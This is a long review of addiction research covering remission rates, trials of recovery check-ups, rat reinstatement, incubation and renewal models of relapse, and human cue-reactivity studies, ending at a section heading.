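Heilig and colleagues question whether everyone the surveys count as remitted was ever addicted. They cite a study in which researchers interviewed people twice, five years apart, about whether they had ever been dependent on alcohol. Anyone who had been dependent by the first interview should still qualify at the second. Among those recruited from treatment, about 90% of the women and 95% of the men qualified again. In a community sample, only about 30% of the women and 65% of the men did.

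This is a more serious objection than the claim that surveys miss addicts, because it means that surveys may include many mild or mistaken cases that soon appear to remit. But it probably does not overturn Heyman's main finding. If a survey finds 100 people with a past or present addiction, 80 of them in remission, and 40 of those 80 were never addicted, the true remission rate is 40 out of 60, or 67%. The rate would fall below half only if more than 60 of the 80 had never been addicted. Surveys can also undercount remission, since people who recovered long ago may forget their symptoms and not be counted.

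Heilig and colleagues also note that Heyman's half-lives leave out opioids. Across long-term studies of opioid addiction, fewer than 30% of surviving patients were stably abstinent after 10 to 30 years, and patients die at about 15 times the rate of the general population. Many of these studies began with people in treatment, so clinic bias may affect the abstinence figure too. Still, opioid addiction may not follow the course Heyman found for cocaine and cannabis.

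The two sides are now fairly close on how long addiction lasts. Heilig and colleagues no longer treat a chronic, relapsing course as a defining feature of addiction. They say it fits some populations much better than others, and note that about 10% of people with alcohol dependence in the survey never remitted. Heyman accepts that some people fit the "chronic disease" label, including the roughly 5% of cocaine users who remain dependent well into their forties. McLellan has also narrowed the claim, writing with White in *Addiction as a Chronic Disorder* (2008) that most alcohol and drug problems are not chronic, and that clinicians cannot yet predict which early cases will become chronic.

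Heyman still disagrees with Heilig and colleagues about whether addiction is a disease. He mainly argues that people quit for the kinds of reasons that affect ordinary decisions, such as family, money and the law. When alcohol prices rose sharply in Canada during the Prohibition era, cases of liver cirrhosis fell by about a third, which suggests that even heavy drinkers cut down. He argues that schizophrenia does not respond to prices or laws in this way. Heilig and colleagues agree that people with addictions can still choose, and often choose well, but they think addiction changes the brain in ways that make harmful choices more likely. They consider the disease label justified because it helps identify people who benefit from treatment.

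Brain scans have not settled whether addiction is a chronic disease. Heilig and colleagues concede that no scan can diagnose addiction, that many of the structural differences also occur in other psychiatric disorders, and that most human studies cannot show whether drug use caused them. Satel and Lilienfeld (2014), in *Addiction and the Brain-Disease Fallacy*, object that the brain is not necessarily the most useful level for understanding or treating addiction, though they accept that medication has a place. A 2026 review, *Beyond the brain circuit*, concludes that the brain changes are real but that the brain can adapt again under different conditions. Much of the remaining dispute is about how to use the word "disease", and resolving it would not determine how long a clinic should stay in touch with its patients.

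### Trials of continuing care

The practical proposal is easier to test. If severe addiction tends to return, clinics that monitor patients after discharge and bring them back quickly should get better results than clinics that wait for patients to ask for help. The lower relapse rate among people with professional support in the Chinese study fits this prediction, but the researchers did not assign the support at random.

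Scott and colleagues describe a randomised trial of recovery check-ups in Chicago. It included 448 people, most of them dependent on cocaine, opiates or alcohol. Researchers interviewed everyone every three months for two years. In the check-up group, anyone who needed treatment again also met a "linkage manager", who discussed their motivation to change and helped them return to treatment. The control group had only the interviews.

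| Outcome over two years | Check-ups | Interviews only |
|---|---|---|
| Returned to treatment | 64% | 51% |
| Time until return | 376 days | 600 days |
| Average days in treatment | 62 | 40 |
| In need of treatment at two years | 43% | 56% |

The last result matters most, because a programme designed to send people back to treatment can be expected to increase treatment. The difference of 13 percentage points means about eight people had to receive check-ups for one fewer to need treatment after two years. Regular interviews may themselves help people stay well, so the trial may understate the benefit of check-ups over no contact.

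The participants were a high-risk group, of whom 77% had another psychiatric disorder and 54% had been homeless at some point. The result supports continuing care for people like them, but not lifelong monitoring for everyone who has ever met the criteria for addiction. Only 60% of those the linkage managers helped back into treatment stayed for at least 14 days. Those who did were more likely to be in recovery at the end of the quarter (26% compared with 16%), although they may already have been more determined to stop.

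## How relapse is modelled in rats, and how well the model predicts human relapse

Ethics committees would not let researchers addict people to heroin, withhold it and then test what makes them start again, but they allow comparable experiments on rats. Most of these use the reinstatement procedure. Researchers train a rat to press a lever for a drug, then extinguish the pressing by no longer delivering the drug. They then test whether an event, usually a small dose of the drug, a drug cue or a stressor, brings the pressing back. This return of extinguished drug seeking is called reinstatement.

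### The standard experiment

Building on earlier work with monkeys and rats, de Wit and Stewart (1981), in *Reinstatement of Cocaine-Reinforced Responding in the Rat*, ran a thin tube from a pump into each rat's jugular vein. Each lever press delivered 1 mg of cocaine per kilogram of body weight. Once the rats pressed steadily, the researchers began each daily session with one to two hours of access to cocaine, then disconnected the pump. Pressing rose for 10 to 20 minutes and then died away.

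After the rats had gone an hour without cocaine, the researchers injected some through the catheter, regardless of what each rat was doing. All five rats were tested with 0.5, 1 and 2 mg/kg. On average, they pressed much more after each dose, even though pressing no longer produced anything. This effect is called drug priming. Larger doses delayed the presses but led to more of them overall.

Cocaine makes rats more active, so they might have hit the lever by accident. To check, de Wit and Stewart gave some rats a second lever that had never delivered anything, and these rats rarely pressed it after priming. Rats that had learned to press for food did not press more after cocaine either. Amphetamine, which has similar effects to cocaine, strongly revived cocaine seeking. The median was 35 presses in three hours after 1 mg/kg of amphetamine and zero after salt water. Alcohol had no effect.

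A cue worked less well. Of twelve rats that had heard a tone with every infusion, 66% pressed after the first test tone, compared with 28% of seven rats that had heard the tone at unrelated times. Only about 16% of the first group pressed on the next two tests.

Later researchers spread the experiment over several weeks. The cocaine experiments in *An endogenous GLP-1 circuit engages VTA GABA neurons* follow a typical schedule for the first three of these steps:

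1. Researchers implant the catheter and let the rat recover for a week.
2. The rat presses an active lever for cocaine in daily two-hour sessions for 21 days. An inactive lever beside it does nothing. In many experiments a light or tone accompanies each infusion.
3. The researchers replace the cocaine with salt water. Daily sessions continue until the rat presses the active lever less than 15% as often as on its last day with cocaine, which usually takes about a week.
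4. On the test day the rat receives a priming dose, the light or tone, or a stressor, but no drug for pressing. Kupferschmidt, Brown and Erb (2011), in *A Procedure for Studying the Footshock-Induced Reinstatement of Cocaine Seeking*, describe the version with electric shocks to the feet.

The main measure is how many times the rat presses the active lever, compared with the last extinction sessions. The inactive lever is a check for general restlessness. If a rat presses the active lever 40 times and the inactive one 5 times, restlessness cannot explain the difference.

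### How closely the procedure resembles human relapse

A rat model of relapse can have three kinds of validity. It has face validity if the rats' behaviour resembles human relapse, and construct validity if the same causes produce the behaviour in rats and people. It has predictive validity if results in rats predict results in people, such as which medicines will help patients.

*Sex differences in stress-modulated cocaine vulnerability* (Martínez-Caballero, Calpe-López and colleagues, 2025) argues that the reinstatement procedure models human relapse well, because drug seeking resumes after a gap in both rodents and people, similar triggers bring it back, and treatments that prevent reinstatement in rodents also reduce relapse in people. However, a 2026 monkey study, *Sex, social rank, and nicotine co-administration shape cocaine- and cocaethylene-induced reinstatement*, reports that many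 reinstatement procedures correspond poorly to relapse in patients, and that some results are the opposite of what happens in patients.

The procedure has face validity as a model of drug seeking that returns after a gap, but it doesn't reproduce how the gap usually comes about in people. Few people quit through extinction. They more often stop because they are losing a job or a marriage over the drug, or because something better is available, and neither reason applies to a rat alone in a box with two levers.

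The drug is also missing from the test. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Retrieval-Extinction Procedures in Preventing Relapse* points out that people who relapse get the drug they seek, while a rat in a reinstatement test presses a lever and gets none. Rodríguez-Lausell and colleagues describe an experiment in which a reminder of extinction reduced alcohol seeking when rats changed settings, but did not curb their drinking once alcohol was available again. A treatment that works in a drug-free test may therefore fail for a patient who can easily get the drug.

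In drug priming, the experimenter gives the rat its first dose, whereas a person who relapses has usually chosen to take it. Priming therefore models how a lapse turns into a relapse better than it models why the lapse happened.

It is harder to judge construct validity, meaning whether relapse has the same causes in rats as in people. Drugs, cues and stress revive drug seeking in rats, and people report the same triggers. This suggests some shared causes, but similar behaviour can have different causes. Patients often blame low mood for relapse, yet *Negative Affective States Are Not Detected in Rats* reports no sign of negative emotional states in rats after a course of oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, that makes drug seeking increase during abstinence. Either rats can relapse without feeling bad, or the available tests cannot detect these states.

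### Rats that stop for other reasons

Several newer models leave out extinction. The simplest is forced abstinence, in which the rat spends days or weeks in its home cage without the drug and then returns to the box for a test. This resembles a stay in prison or a residential clinic. Leaving out extinction can change the results. *N-acetylcysteine in substance use disorder* lists experiments in which N-acetylcysteine, an antioxidant, reduced cue-triggered nicotine seeking in male rats after extinction but not after abstinence in the home cage.

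In punishment models, the drug remains available, but pressing the lever for it also brings a shock. Most rats cut down, but some continue, and researchers use those rats to model compulsive use. In *Incubation of methamphetamine craving in punishment-resistant individuals*, rats that had kept taking methamphetamine despite shocks pressed the lever more on day 15 of withdrawal than those that had stopped. The overall group difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so this is only weak evidence that compulsive users are more prone to relapse.

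In choice models, rats choose between a drug and another reward. Venniro and colleagues (2018), in *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models*, trained rats to press one lever for a drug and another to open a door to another rat. When the rats had to choose, they opened the door more than 90% of the time, according to NIDA's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019). The choice did not depend on the rat's sex, the drug, the dose or the rat's score on a measure of addiction modelled on diagnostic criteria.

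The researchers then compared rats that had given up methamphetamine for company with rats that had simply lost access to it. They tested both groups on days 1, 15 and 45 of abstinence. The approximate number of presses on the drug lever in 30 minutes was:

| Group | Day 1 | Day 15 | Day 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced abstinence, females | 25 | 38 | 38 |
| Forced abstinence, males | 15 | 35 | 32 |
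| Social choice, females | 19 | 20 | 27 |
| Social choice, males | 20 | 21 | 25 |

Drug seeking grew during forced abstinence, a pattern called incubation of craving, but did not grow significantly in rats that had chosen company. But those rats still pressed about 20 times in half an hour, so social contact prevented the increase without eliminating drug seeking. The gap between the groups had also narrowed by day 45. In a follow-up with heroin, *Operant Social Reward Decreases Incubation of Heroin Craving* (2019), drug seeking grew less over 15 days in rats given the choice of company than in rats under forced abstinence.

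Like company, sweetened water can compete with a drug. *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* cites an experiment in which 94% of rats preferred it to intravenous cocaine. These results have led some researchers to doubt whether rats in standard experiments are addicted in the human sense, since they may take the drug mainly because the box contains nothing better. But a strong response to alternatives does not rule out addiction, since Heyman's evidence on family, money and the law suggests that people with addictions respond to them too.

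Rats do not always prefer other rewards to drugs. Venniro and colleagues found that rats chose company less reliably if it came after a delay or with a shock. These conditions may be closer to those of many patients, for whom the rewards of abstinence are slow and uncertain. *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model* reports that rats preferred alcohol to company, and *Extended heroin access increases heroin choices over a potent nondrug alternative* reports that rats with longer daily access to heroin chose it more often. Companions can also act as drug cues. In one cocaine experiment that Rodríguez-Lausell and colleagues describe, drug seeking returned in the old setting only if a social cue was present.

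### Opioids and sex differences

Opioid experiments now cover much longer periods of abstinence. In *Persistent vulnerability to heroin relapse across the adult lifespan in rats*, Madangopal, Drake and colleagues (2026) taught rats that one light meant a lever would deliver heroin and another meant it would not. After 385 days of abstinence, a large part of a rat's adult life, the rats still pressed the lever more after the heroin light, although only 13 rats remained by then.

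The researchers next extinguished this response and gave the rats a priming dose of heroin. Pressing returned when the heroin light came on, but not when the other light did. Priming therefore depends on what the animal has learned to expect in its surroundings. If the same holds for people, a single dose is more dangerous in a place where more of the drug is usually available.

Another group tried to model patients who take a prescribed opioid. In *Effect of chronic delivery of the NOP/MOR partial agonist AT-201*, researchers implanted small pumps in rats that had stopped taking heroin. The pumps released an experimental medicine continuously while the researchers tested the rats for heroin seeking. Many experiments instead give a single injection before a test, which is less like daily treatment.

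De Wit and Stewart used only male rats, and Rodríguez-Lausell and colleagues note that most later animal studies of relapse also used males. Studies of both sexes have had inconsistent results. *Thalamo-accumbal circuit adaptations following extended oxycodone abstinence* (2026) compared seven female rats with eight males after 14 days of abstinence. The females sought oxycodone more than the males did, and only the females' drug seeking had increased since early abstinence. Madangopal and colleagues studied heroin in two larger groups and found no sex differences.

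Hormones complicate comparisons between male and female rats. In *Effects of sex and estrous cycle on extended-access oxycodone self-administration*, Patel and Loweth (2024) tracked the rats' reproductive cycles because long opioid exposure can disrupt the cycle and lower hormone levels. A difference between the sexes could therefore reflect the drug's effect on hormones as well as any difference that existed before exposure.

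Martínez-Caballero and colleagues conclude that female rodents are more vulnerable than males to cocaine, especially in self-administration experiments. The human evidence is less consistent. Some studies of people in treatment found that women had shorter periods of abstinence and stronger craving, but a recent review of clinical studies did not support the idea that women are more prone to stimulant craving.

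### Whether medicines that work in rats work in patients

*Translating medication effects for alcohol use disorder* (Nieto, Donato and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of how well the rat model predicts results in patients. It compares how strongly eight medicines reduced alcohol seeking in 18 reinstatement studies with their effects in clinical trials. Medicines that worked better in rats were also somewhat better at preventing patients from returning to any drinking. The slope was 0.20, so an extra standard deviation of benefit in rats went with an extra fifth of a standard deviation in patients.

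This support is modest, partly because "any drinking" includes single lapses. Reinstatement results did not predict return to heavy drinking, any of the other four drinking outcomes, or effects on craving in human laboratory studies. The one positive result had a one-sided p-value of 0.05, which only just meets the usual standard. Nieto and colleagues made 18 comparisons, testing three animal measures against six trial outcomes, so about one result this strong could be expected by chance.

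The analysis also covered only medicines that researchers had tested in people. Compounds that fail in rats seldom reach human trials, so the analysis cannot show how often such compounds would have helped patients. Tests in which animals receive the addictive drug may be more informative. A 2026 review, *Translational medications development for methamphetamine use disorder*, finds that results from animal self-administration agree moderately with real-world outcomes, though less than human laboratory measures do.

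Results have varied widely between medicines. The table's two effect sizes for heavy drinking come from *Leveraging meta-regression to test if medication effects on cue-induced craving are associated*. A negative number favours the medicine over the comparison treatment, and zero means no difference.

| Medicine | Reinstatement in rats | Results in patients |
|---|---|---|
| Naltrexone | Reduced cue-triggered alcohol seeking | Modestly reduces heavy drinking; a standard treatment |
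| Acamprosate | Reduced cue-triggered alcohol seeking | Helps some patients abstain; almost no effect on heavy drinking (−0.01) |
| Baclofen | Reduced cue-triggered alcohol seeking | Mixed trials; slightly more heavy drinking on average (+0.11) |
| N-acetylcysteine | Reduced cue-triggered nicotine seeking in most experiments on males, but not in one on females | No overall benefit in the main cocaine and methamphetamine trials |
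| Clonidine and similar drugs | Reduced stress-triggered heroin and cocaine seeking | Reduced stress-related craving, and first heroin lapses in one trial |
| CRF1 blockers | Reduced stress-triggered alcohol seeking | Failed in alcohol trials |

Doctors had evidence on naltrexone and acamprosate from alcohol patients before most of the reinstatement experiments with these medicines, and the rat results agreed with what was already known. Clonidine is a better example of a prediction, because the stress experiments in rats came before the heroin trial.

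## Drug cues, and why responses to them can grow during abstinence

In rats, a light or tone that once accompanied a drug can revive drug seeking. In people, researchers usually study drug cues by measuring cue reactivity, which is how a person's bodily, brain or reported response to a drug cue differs from their response to a neutral cue.

Researchers need the neutral cue because looking at any picture or holding any object can change someone's mood or heart rate. If a smoker's craving rises by 15 points on a 100-point scale after seeing pictures of smoking and by 5 points after seeing neutral pictures, the cue reactivity is the difference, 10 points.

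### A laboratory session

Bedi, Preston and colleagues (2011), in *Incubation of cue-induced cigarette craving during abstinence in human smokers*, gave each participant two sets of cues in separate rooms, in random order. In one room, the smoker looked at 30 smoking-related photographs while holding a lit cigarette. In the other, the smoker looked at neutral pictures while holding a pencil cut to the length of a cigarette, and a scented candle replaced the smell of smoke.

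Before and after each set, participants completed questionnaires about craving and mood. The researchers also measured heart rate, blood pressure and the stress hormone cortisol. The smoking cues increased craving and bad mood more than the neutral cues did, but had no distinct effect on any bodily measure.

*A Scoping Review on Cue Reactivity in Methamphetamine Use Disorder* (Seow, Ong and colleagues, 2020) covers 32 articles, most of which used photographs or videos as cues. Methamphetamine cues generally raised craving, heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance, which increases when a person sweats slightly. In one study, however, heart rate fell after participants saw photographs and video but not after they saw drug equipment. People also craved methamphetamine more after seeing it taken the way they preferred, whether smoked or snorted.

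Reported craving is easy to measure, but cues can raise it only slightly. Witteman, Post and colleagues (2015), in *Cue reactivity and its relation to craving and relapse in alcohol dependence*, showed advertisements to alcohol-dependent patients in a Dutch detoxification clinic. On a 100-point scale, median craving was 14 after alcohol advertisements and 5 after soft drink advertisements, and 39% of the patients reported no extra craving after the alcohol advertisements. Witteman and colleagues suggest that craving may have been low because the patients could not get alcohol in the clinic.

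### Brain responses and later relapse

Many researchers now measure cue reactivity with functional MRI (fMRI), which detects the changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. *Cue-Elicited Brain Activity and Treatment Outcomes in Substance Use Disorders* (Evohr, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) combined 51 fMRI studies of adults in treatment, with nearly 1,800 participants. Drug cues produced more activity than neutral cues in several regions, including the insula, which helps people sense the state of their own bodies, and the cingulate cortex, parts of which help direct attention to important things.

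Fourteen of the studies, with 456 participants, linked scans taken before treatment to later outcomes such as abstinence, relapse or reduced craving. Patients whose insula and mid-cingulate cortex responded less to drug cues tended to do better, but in the subgenual part of the cingulate, a stronger response went with better outcomes. In 19 studies that scanned patients more than once, the response to drug cues in the insula and several other regions fell after treatment began.

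The link between brain response and outcome is tentative, and Evohr and colleagues describe their findings as "hypothesis-generating rather than definitive". Their analysis drew on studies that reported such a link, so it could easily have missed studies that looked for one and found nothing. A test for reporting bias raised concerns about three of the regions linked to outcomes, two in the cingulate area and one in the precuneus, but not about the insula. Plots of the results also showed some signs of the pattern that appears when small studies with weak results go unpublished. The studies rarely reported effect sizes in a standard form, so nobody can tell from them how much a weaker insula response improves a patient's chances.

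MacNiven, Jensen and colleagues (2018), in *Association of Neural Responses to Drug Cues With Subsequent Relapse*, scanned the brains of 36 US veterans in residential treatment for cocaine or amphetamine addiction and followed them after discharge. In each trial, the patient saw an abstract shape for two seconds, then a picture of a drug, food or an everyday object, and rated how much they wanted it. The researchers counted any later stimulant use as relapse. Three months after treatment, 12 patients had relapsed, 21 had not, and three had no recorded outcome.

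Patients with a stronger drug-cue response in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward and motivation, tended to relapse sooner. The hazard of relapse was 2.3 times as high for each one-unit increase in the response (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 3.8). Neither general craving nor ratings of the drug pictures predicted relapse. On average, patients said they wanted the drugs less than the everyday objects.

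A model that combined the accumbens response with age classified 25 of the 33 patients correctly, compared with 21 if every patient had been predicted to stay abstinent. The scans therefore added some information, but too little to guide an individual patient's care, and the sample was small.

Witteman and colleagues found no such link in 68 alcohol patients. Within three months of discharge, 66% had drunk any alcohol and 40% had drunk six or more units on one occasion. Neither heart-rate responses nor craving after the alcohol advertisements predicted who drank, and neither did the number of alcohol advertisements patients noticed after discharge, about five a day. However, only 37 patients returned their advertisement diaries, and those who did not were more likely to have drunk. The study measured heart rhythm and craving, so it does not directly contradict the fMRI results, but it shows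 that a measurable response to a cue in a clinic can be a poor predictor of drinking after discharge.

### Growing drug seeking in rats

In 1986 Frank Gawin and Herbert Kleber suggested that cocaine users' response to drug cues grows during early abstinence. *Translational Research on Incubation of Cocaine Craving* (Li, Venniro and Shaham, 2016) recounts that other researchers soon found that cocaine patients' everyday craving fell during the first month, and the idea was largely forgotten. Those researchers had measured craving without presenting cues, so they had not tested Gawin and Kleber's idea.

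Grimm, Hope and colleagues (2001), in *Incubation of cocaine craving after withdrawal*, revived the idea with an experiment on rats. For ten days, rats could press a lever for cocaine in two three-hour sessions a day, and they took about 55 infusions daily. A light above the cage was on whenever cocaine was available, and a five-second tone and light accompanied each infusion. The researchers then removed the lever and kept the cage light off. They divided the rats into seven groups and tested each group after a different delay of 1, 2, 4, 7, 15, 29 or 60 days.

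In the first test, the researchers returned the lever and switched on the cage light, but pressing produced neither cocaine nor the tone and light. Each rat went through six to eight one-hour sessions, until it pressed fewer than 15 times in a session. The second test began five minutes later. Each press now produced the tone and light, but still no cocaine. In both tests, rats pressed least after one day without cocaine and most after 60 days. In the first test, rats tested on day 15 or later pressed significantly more than rats tested on day 1.

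This was the same incubation of craving that Venniro and colleagues later found in rats under forced abstinence. Each group had its first test on a different day, so earlier tests could not have affected the results. In a longer experiment reported by Li and colleagues, rats still pressed more after 180 days than after one. *Incubation of cocaine craving after withdrawal* (2004), a review of the rat experiments, describes the effect as "long-lasting, but not permanent".

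The time course depends on the drug. Heroin seeking in rats peaks around day 14, according to *Insular cortex subregions have distinct roles in cued heroin seeking*. Incubation also occurs with ordinary rewards such as sucrose. In *Inactivation of NMDAR and CaMKII signaling within the prelimbic cortex*, Huerta Sanchez, Siao and colleagues (2026) found that blocking certain signals in the front of the brain prevented the effect for both sucrose and cocaine. Incubation therefore seems to be partly a general effect of losing access to a reward.

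### A receptor change in the nucleus accumbens

Researchers have linked incubation of cocaine seeking to cells in the nucleus accumbens responding more strongly to incoming signals. Neurons signal these cells by releasing glutamate, a chemical that attaches to AMPA receptors and opens them, letting in charged particles. Most of these receptors normally keep calcium out. During a long period without cocaine, the cells add AMPA receptors that let calcium through. This strengthens the connection, so the same incoming signal, such as one set off by a drug cue, has a larger effect on the cell.

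*Targeting Neuroplasticity in Substance Use Disorders* estimates that, after incubation, calcium-permeable receptors carry about a quarter of the signal that passes through AMPA receptors in these cells. There is good evidence that they help cause the increased drug seeking. When researchers infuse a blocker of these receptors into a rat's accumbens, or make the cells withdraw the receptors from their surface, the rat seeks less cocaine. According to the same review, incubation of methamphetamine seeking also depends on these receptors.

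The extra receptors probably help sustain incubation, but something else must start it. *Emergence of Endocytosis-Dependent mGlu1 LTD at Nucleus Accumbens Synapses After Withdrawal* reports that the receptors appear after about a month and last until at least day 80, but rats already seek more cocaine by day 15.

### Incubation in people

Bedi and colleagues ran one of the best-controlled human tests. They recruited smokers who were not trying to quit, paid them $30 a day to abstain, and checked daily that they had. They randomly assigned participants to abstain for 7, 14 or 35 days before a single cue session. A separate group abstained for 35 days and had sessions at 7, 14 and 35 days. Eighty-six people finished, about half of those who started.

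On one craving questionnaire, the response to smoking cues was larger after 35 days of abstinence than after 7. The correlation with length of abstinence was modest (0.28), and a second questionnaire did not show the increase. The group that had three sessions showed weaker signs of incubation, perhaps because the repeated sessions partly extinguished the response. Baseline craving, measured before the cues appeared, fell steadily. The results are reasonable evidence that responses to smoking cues do not fade in the first five weeks, and weaker evidence that they grow.

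In *Effects of Length of Abstinence on Decision-Making and Craving in Methamphetamine Abusers*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2013) compared patients at a rehabilitation centre who had been abstinent for between six days and a year. Among the 139 patients who took part in a cue session, cue-induced craving was higher in groups with longer abstinence, up to three months, and lower at six months and a year. Heart rate and blood pressure did not follow this pattern. Seow and colleagues also cite a contrary finding from a brain-scanning study, in which part of the reward system responded less to methamphetamine cues in users who had gone longer without the drug.

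Brain responses to cocaine cues and reported craving changed differently with length of abstinence. Parvaz, Moeller and Goldstein (2016), in *Incubation of Cue-Induced Craving in Adults Addicted to Cocaine Measured by Electroencephalography*, showed pictures of cocaine and its use to 76 people with different lengths of abstinence. They recorded electrical activity at the scalp to measure the late positive potential, a signal that reflects how strongly a picture holds attention. They averaged this signal from 0.4 to 2 seconds after each picture appeared and subtracted the response to neutral pictures.

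| Time abstinent | People | Brain response to cocaine pictures (microvolts) | Craving before the pictures | Extra wanting after cocaine pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 19 | 0.17 | 26.1 | 3.4 |
| 1 week | 20 | 0.36 | 18.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 month | 15 | 1.26 | 10.9 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 12 | 1.17 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| 1 year | 10 | −0.27 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The brain response was highest at one and six months, while both measures of craving were lower in groups with longer abstinence. Parvaz and colleagues suggest that people may be most vulnerable to cocaine cues when they are least aware of their vulnerability. But the late positive potential measures attention rather than desire. Unpleasant pictures also produced responses of about one microvolt in most groups, so a cocaine picture might instead hold a person's attention because it has come to look like a threat.

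Parvaz and colleagues also compared different people at each stage and relied on participants' own reports of how long they had abstained. If people with strong cue responses tend to relapse early, as MacNiven and colleagues' results suggest, fewer of them would reach the one-year group, which could explain its low response. Early relapse could not easily explain the rise between two days and one month, since losing strong responders should lower the average.

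Li and colleagues note that earlier studies of incubation used more vivid cues, such as a lit cigarette or drug equipment. That may be why those studies found that reported craving grew and Parvaz and colleagues did not. Researchers have also reported incubation of craving for alcohol but not for heroin. However, Li and colleagues note that the heroin study did not measure craving in the first week and could have missed an early rise.

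Studies that follow the same patients over time avoid comparing different people. *Translational opportunities in animal and human models to study alcohol use disorder* describes a study in which the brain's response to alcohol cues grew during early abstinence. Patients who took naltrexone did not show this growth and had a lower risk of relapse over three months, but naltrexone could have prevented relapse in other ways. *Neuropsychological Abnormalities Associated with Alcohol Dependence During Long-Term Rehabilitation Treatment* reports repeated tests of inpatients with alcohol dependence over 14 to 26 weeks. Their reported craving fell substantially, but how strongly alcohol pictures drew their attention did not change significantly.

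### Growing cue responses and a falling hazard

Responses to drug cues can grow for weeks, but the hazard of relapse is usually highest in the first days of abstinence, long before this incubation could have much effect.

Part of the answer is that cues are only one influence on drug use. Withdrawal symptoms and everyday craving are strongest early in abstinence and then decline. Suppose seeing a cigarette raises a smoker's craving from 50 to 60 out of 100 on day 7, and from 25 to 43 on day 35. Her response to the cigarette has grown from 10 points to 18, but her peak craving is lower. If her chance of smoking depends on her total craving, it has fallen despite incubation.

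Selection can also hide incubation. If the strongest responders relapse first, the relapse rate among people still abstinent can fall even as each of them becomes more responsive to cues.

People also have some control over whether they encounter a cue. Grimm and colleagues put every rat back in front of the lever, so they measured how strongly a rat responds once it encounters the cues. The risk of relapse also depends on how often people encounter them. A former cocaine user may respond more strongly to a dealer's phone call after two months of abstinence, but be much less likely to get one. People who abstain at home may encounter many cues without using the drug, which may extinguish some of their responses. Therapists have tried to do this deliberately with cue exposure therapy, with little success.

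For patients leaving residential treatment, the conflict may be smaller than it looks, because their relapse curves usually start on the day of discharge, when they have already been abstinent for some time. MacNiven and colleagues' patients were still in treatment when they were scanned, and had last used a stimulant about two months earlier, on average. Such a patient could go home when incubation is well advanced and meet familiar cues all at once. A high hazard in the first week after discharge would then be consistent with incubation, although renewed access to the drug could also produce it.

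Grimm and colleagues concluded that a person is most vulnerable to relapse well after acute withdrawal. As a claim about overall risk, this conflicts with the human relapse curves. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a given encounter with a drug cue may have a stronger effect after several weeks of abstinence than after a few days. To test whether a stronger effect leads to relapse, researchers would need to measure the same people's cue responses repeatedly, record which cues they met in daily life, and follow them until they used the drug or the study ended.

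## Returning to the places where the drug was used

Patients often stop using a drug in one place, such as a residential clinic, and then go home to the place where they used it. Rats returned to the setting where they took a drug can start seeking it again, even after weeks of extinction in a different setting. This effect, called renewal, suggests that what patients learn in a clinic may not carry over to their homes. The best-known human evidence about a change of setting comes from US soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam, but it is harder to interpret than the rat experiments.

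### A setting compared with a single cue

A single cue, such as a tone or the click of a lighter, occurs at a particular moment, while the setting stays the same throughout. The setting can also change what the cue means. A drinker who sees a glass of clear liquid may expect gin in a bar and water in a hospital.

Responses to settings and to single cues also depend on partly different brain regions. Rodríguez-Lausell and colleagues describe cocaine experiments in which researchers temporarily shut down part of the hippocampus, a region important for remembering places, in rats. The rats no longer resumed drug seeking when they returned to the old setting, but a single cue still made them resume it.

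### An experiment with heroin and cocaine

Researchers name renewal designs with three letters, which stand for the settings of learning, extinction and testing. In the ABA design, a rat learns to take a drug in setting A, goes through extinction in setting B and returns to A for the test.

In *Renewal of Drug Seeking by Contextual Cues After Prolonged Extinction in Rats*, Crombag and Shaham (2002) used this design with 33 male rats and a mixture of heroin and cocaine. They made two settings from similar boxes in nearby rooms. One had a striped door, a white light, a running fan and the smell of Vicks VapoRub. The other had a clear door, a red light, no fan and a tray of dilute acetic acid. Each served as setting A for some of the rats in every group, so the features of one box could not explain the results.

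For ten days, pressing the active lever delivered the drug and switched on a light above the lever for 20 seconds. By the last day, the rats were taking about 18 infusions in two hours. They then had 20 daily two-hour extinction sessions, in which pressing still switched on the light and the pump, but the pump no longer held a syringe. Pressing declined similarly in both settings. On the final day, each rat had a two-hour test, again without the drug.

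| Design | Drug taking | Extinction | Test | Rats | Pressing at the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | A | B | A | 13 | Returned to its level before extinction |
| AAA (control) | A | A | A | 6 | Stayed low |
| ABB (control) | A | B | B | 6 | Stayed low |
| AAB (new setting) | A | A | B | 8 | Stayed low |

The AAA and ABB rats had gone just as long without the drug, so time cannot explain why the ABA rats started pressing again. A change of surroundings alone cannot explain it either, because the AAB rats also changed settings. The groups pressed an inactive lever about equally, which suggests that the ABA rats were not just more restless. Pressing produced the same light and pump noise for every group, but drug seeking returned only in the old setting. The AAB group had just eight rats, though, so the researchers could have missed a small effect of moving to a new place.

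### Why extinction depends on its setting

Crombag and Shaham considered three explanations. The first is that setting A might itself be a drug cue, which rats that went through extinction in B had no chance to unlearn. But then rats should have pressed less as soon as they moved from A to B, and they did not. The second is that setting B might suppress drug seeking directly, so that leaving B releases it. Earlier experiments had looked for such direct suppression and had not found it, and the AAB rats did not resume pressing even though they had also left their extinction setting.

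In the third explanation, the light became ambiguous because it came with the drug during training and without it during extinction. The setting determines whether the light brings back the memory of the drug, as in setting A, or of its absence, as in setting B.

This explanation follows Mark Bouton, who argues that extinction depends more on its setting than the original learning does. In his theory, learning that something will not happen may be inherently more sensitive to the surroundings than learning that it will. Animals may also start paying attention to the surroundings when a familiar cue changes meaning. Someone who has always found a shop open has no reason to notice what day it is. If they find it closed one Sunday, they may conclude that it closes on Sundays and still expect it to be open on Monday. In the same way, a rat may learn that the drug is unavailable in setting B and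 still expect it in setting A.

First learning also depends somewhat on its setting. Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011), in *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, trained rats to press a lever for food in setting A. During extinction, rats that moved to setting B pressed less than rats that stayed in A. Extinction and first learning therefore differ only in how much they depend on setting. In another experiment, they repeatedly put rats in setting A without the lever, to weaken any direct link between the place and food. ABA renewal still occurred, which is further evidence against the idea that the old setting is just another cue.

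### Moving to a new place

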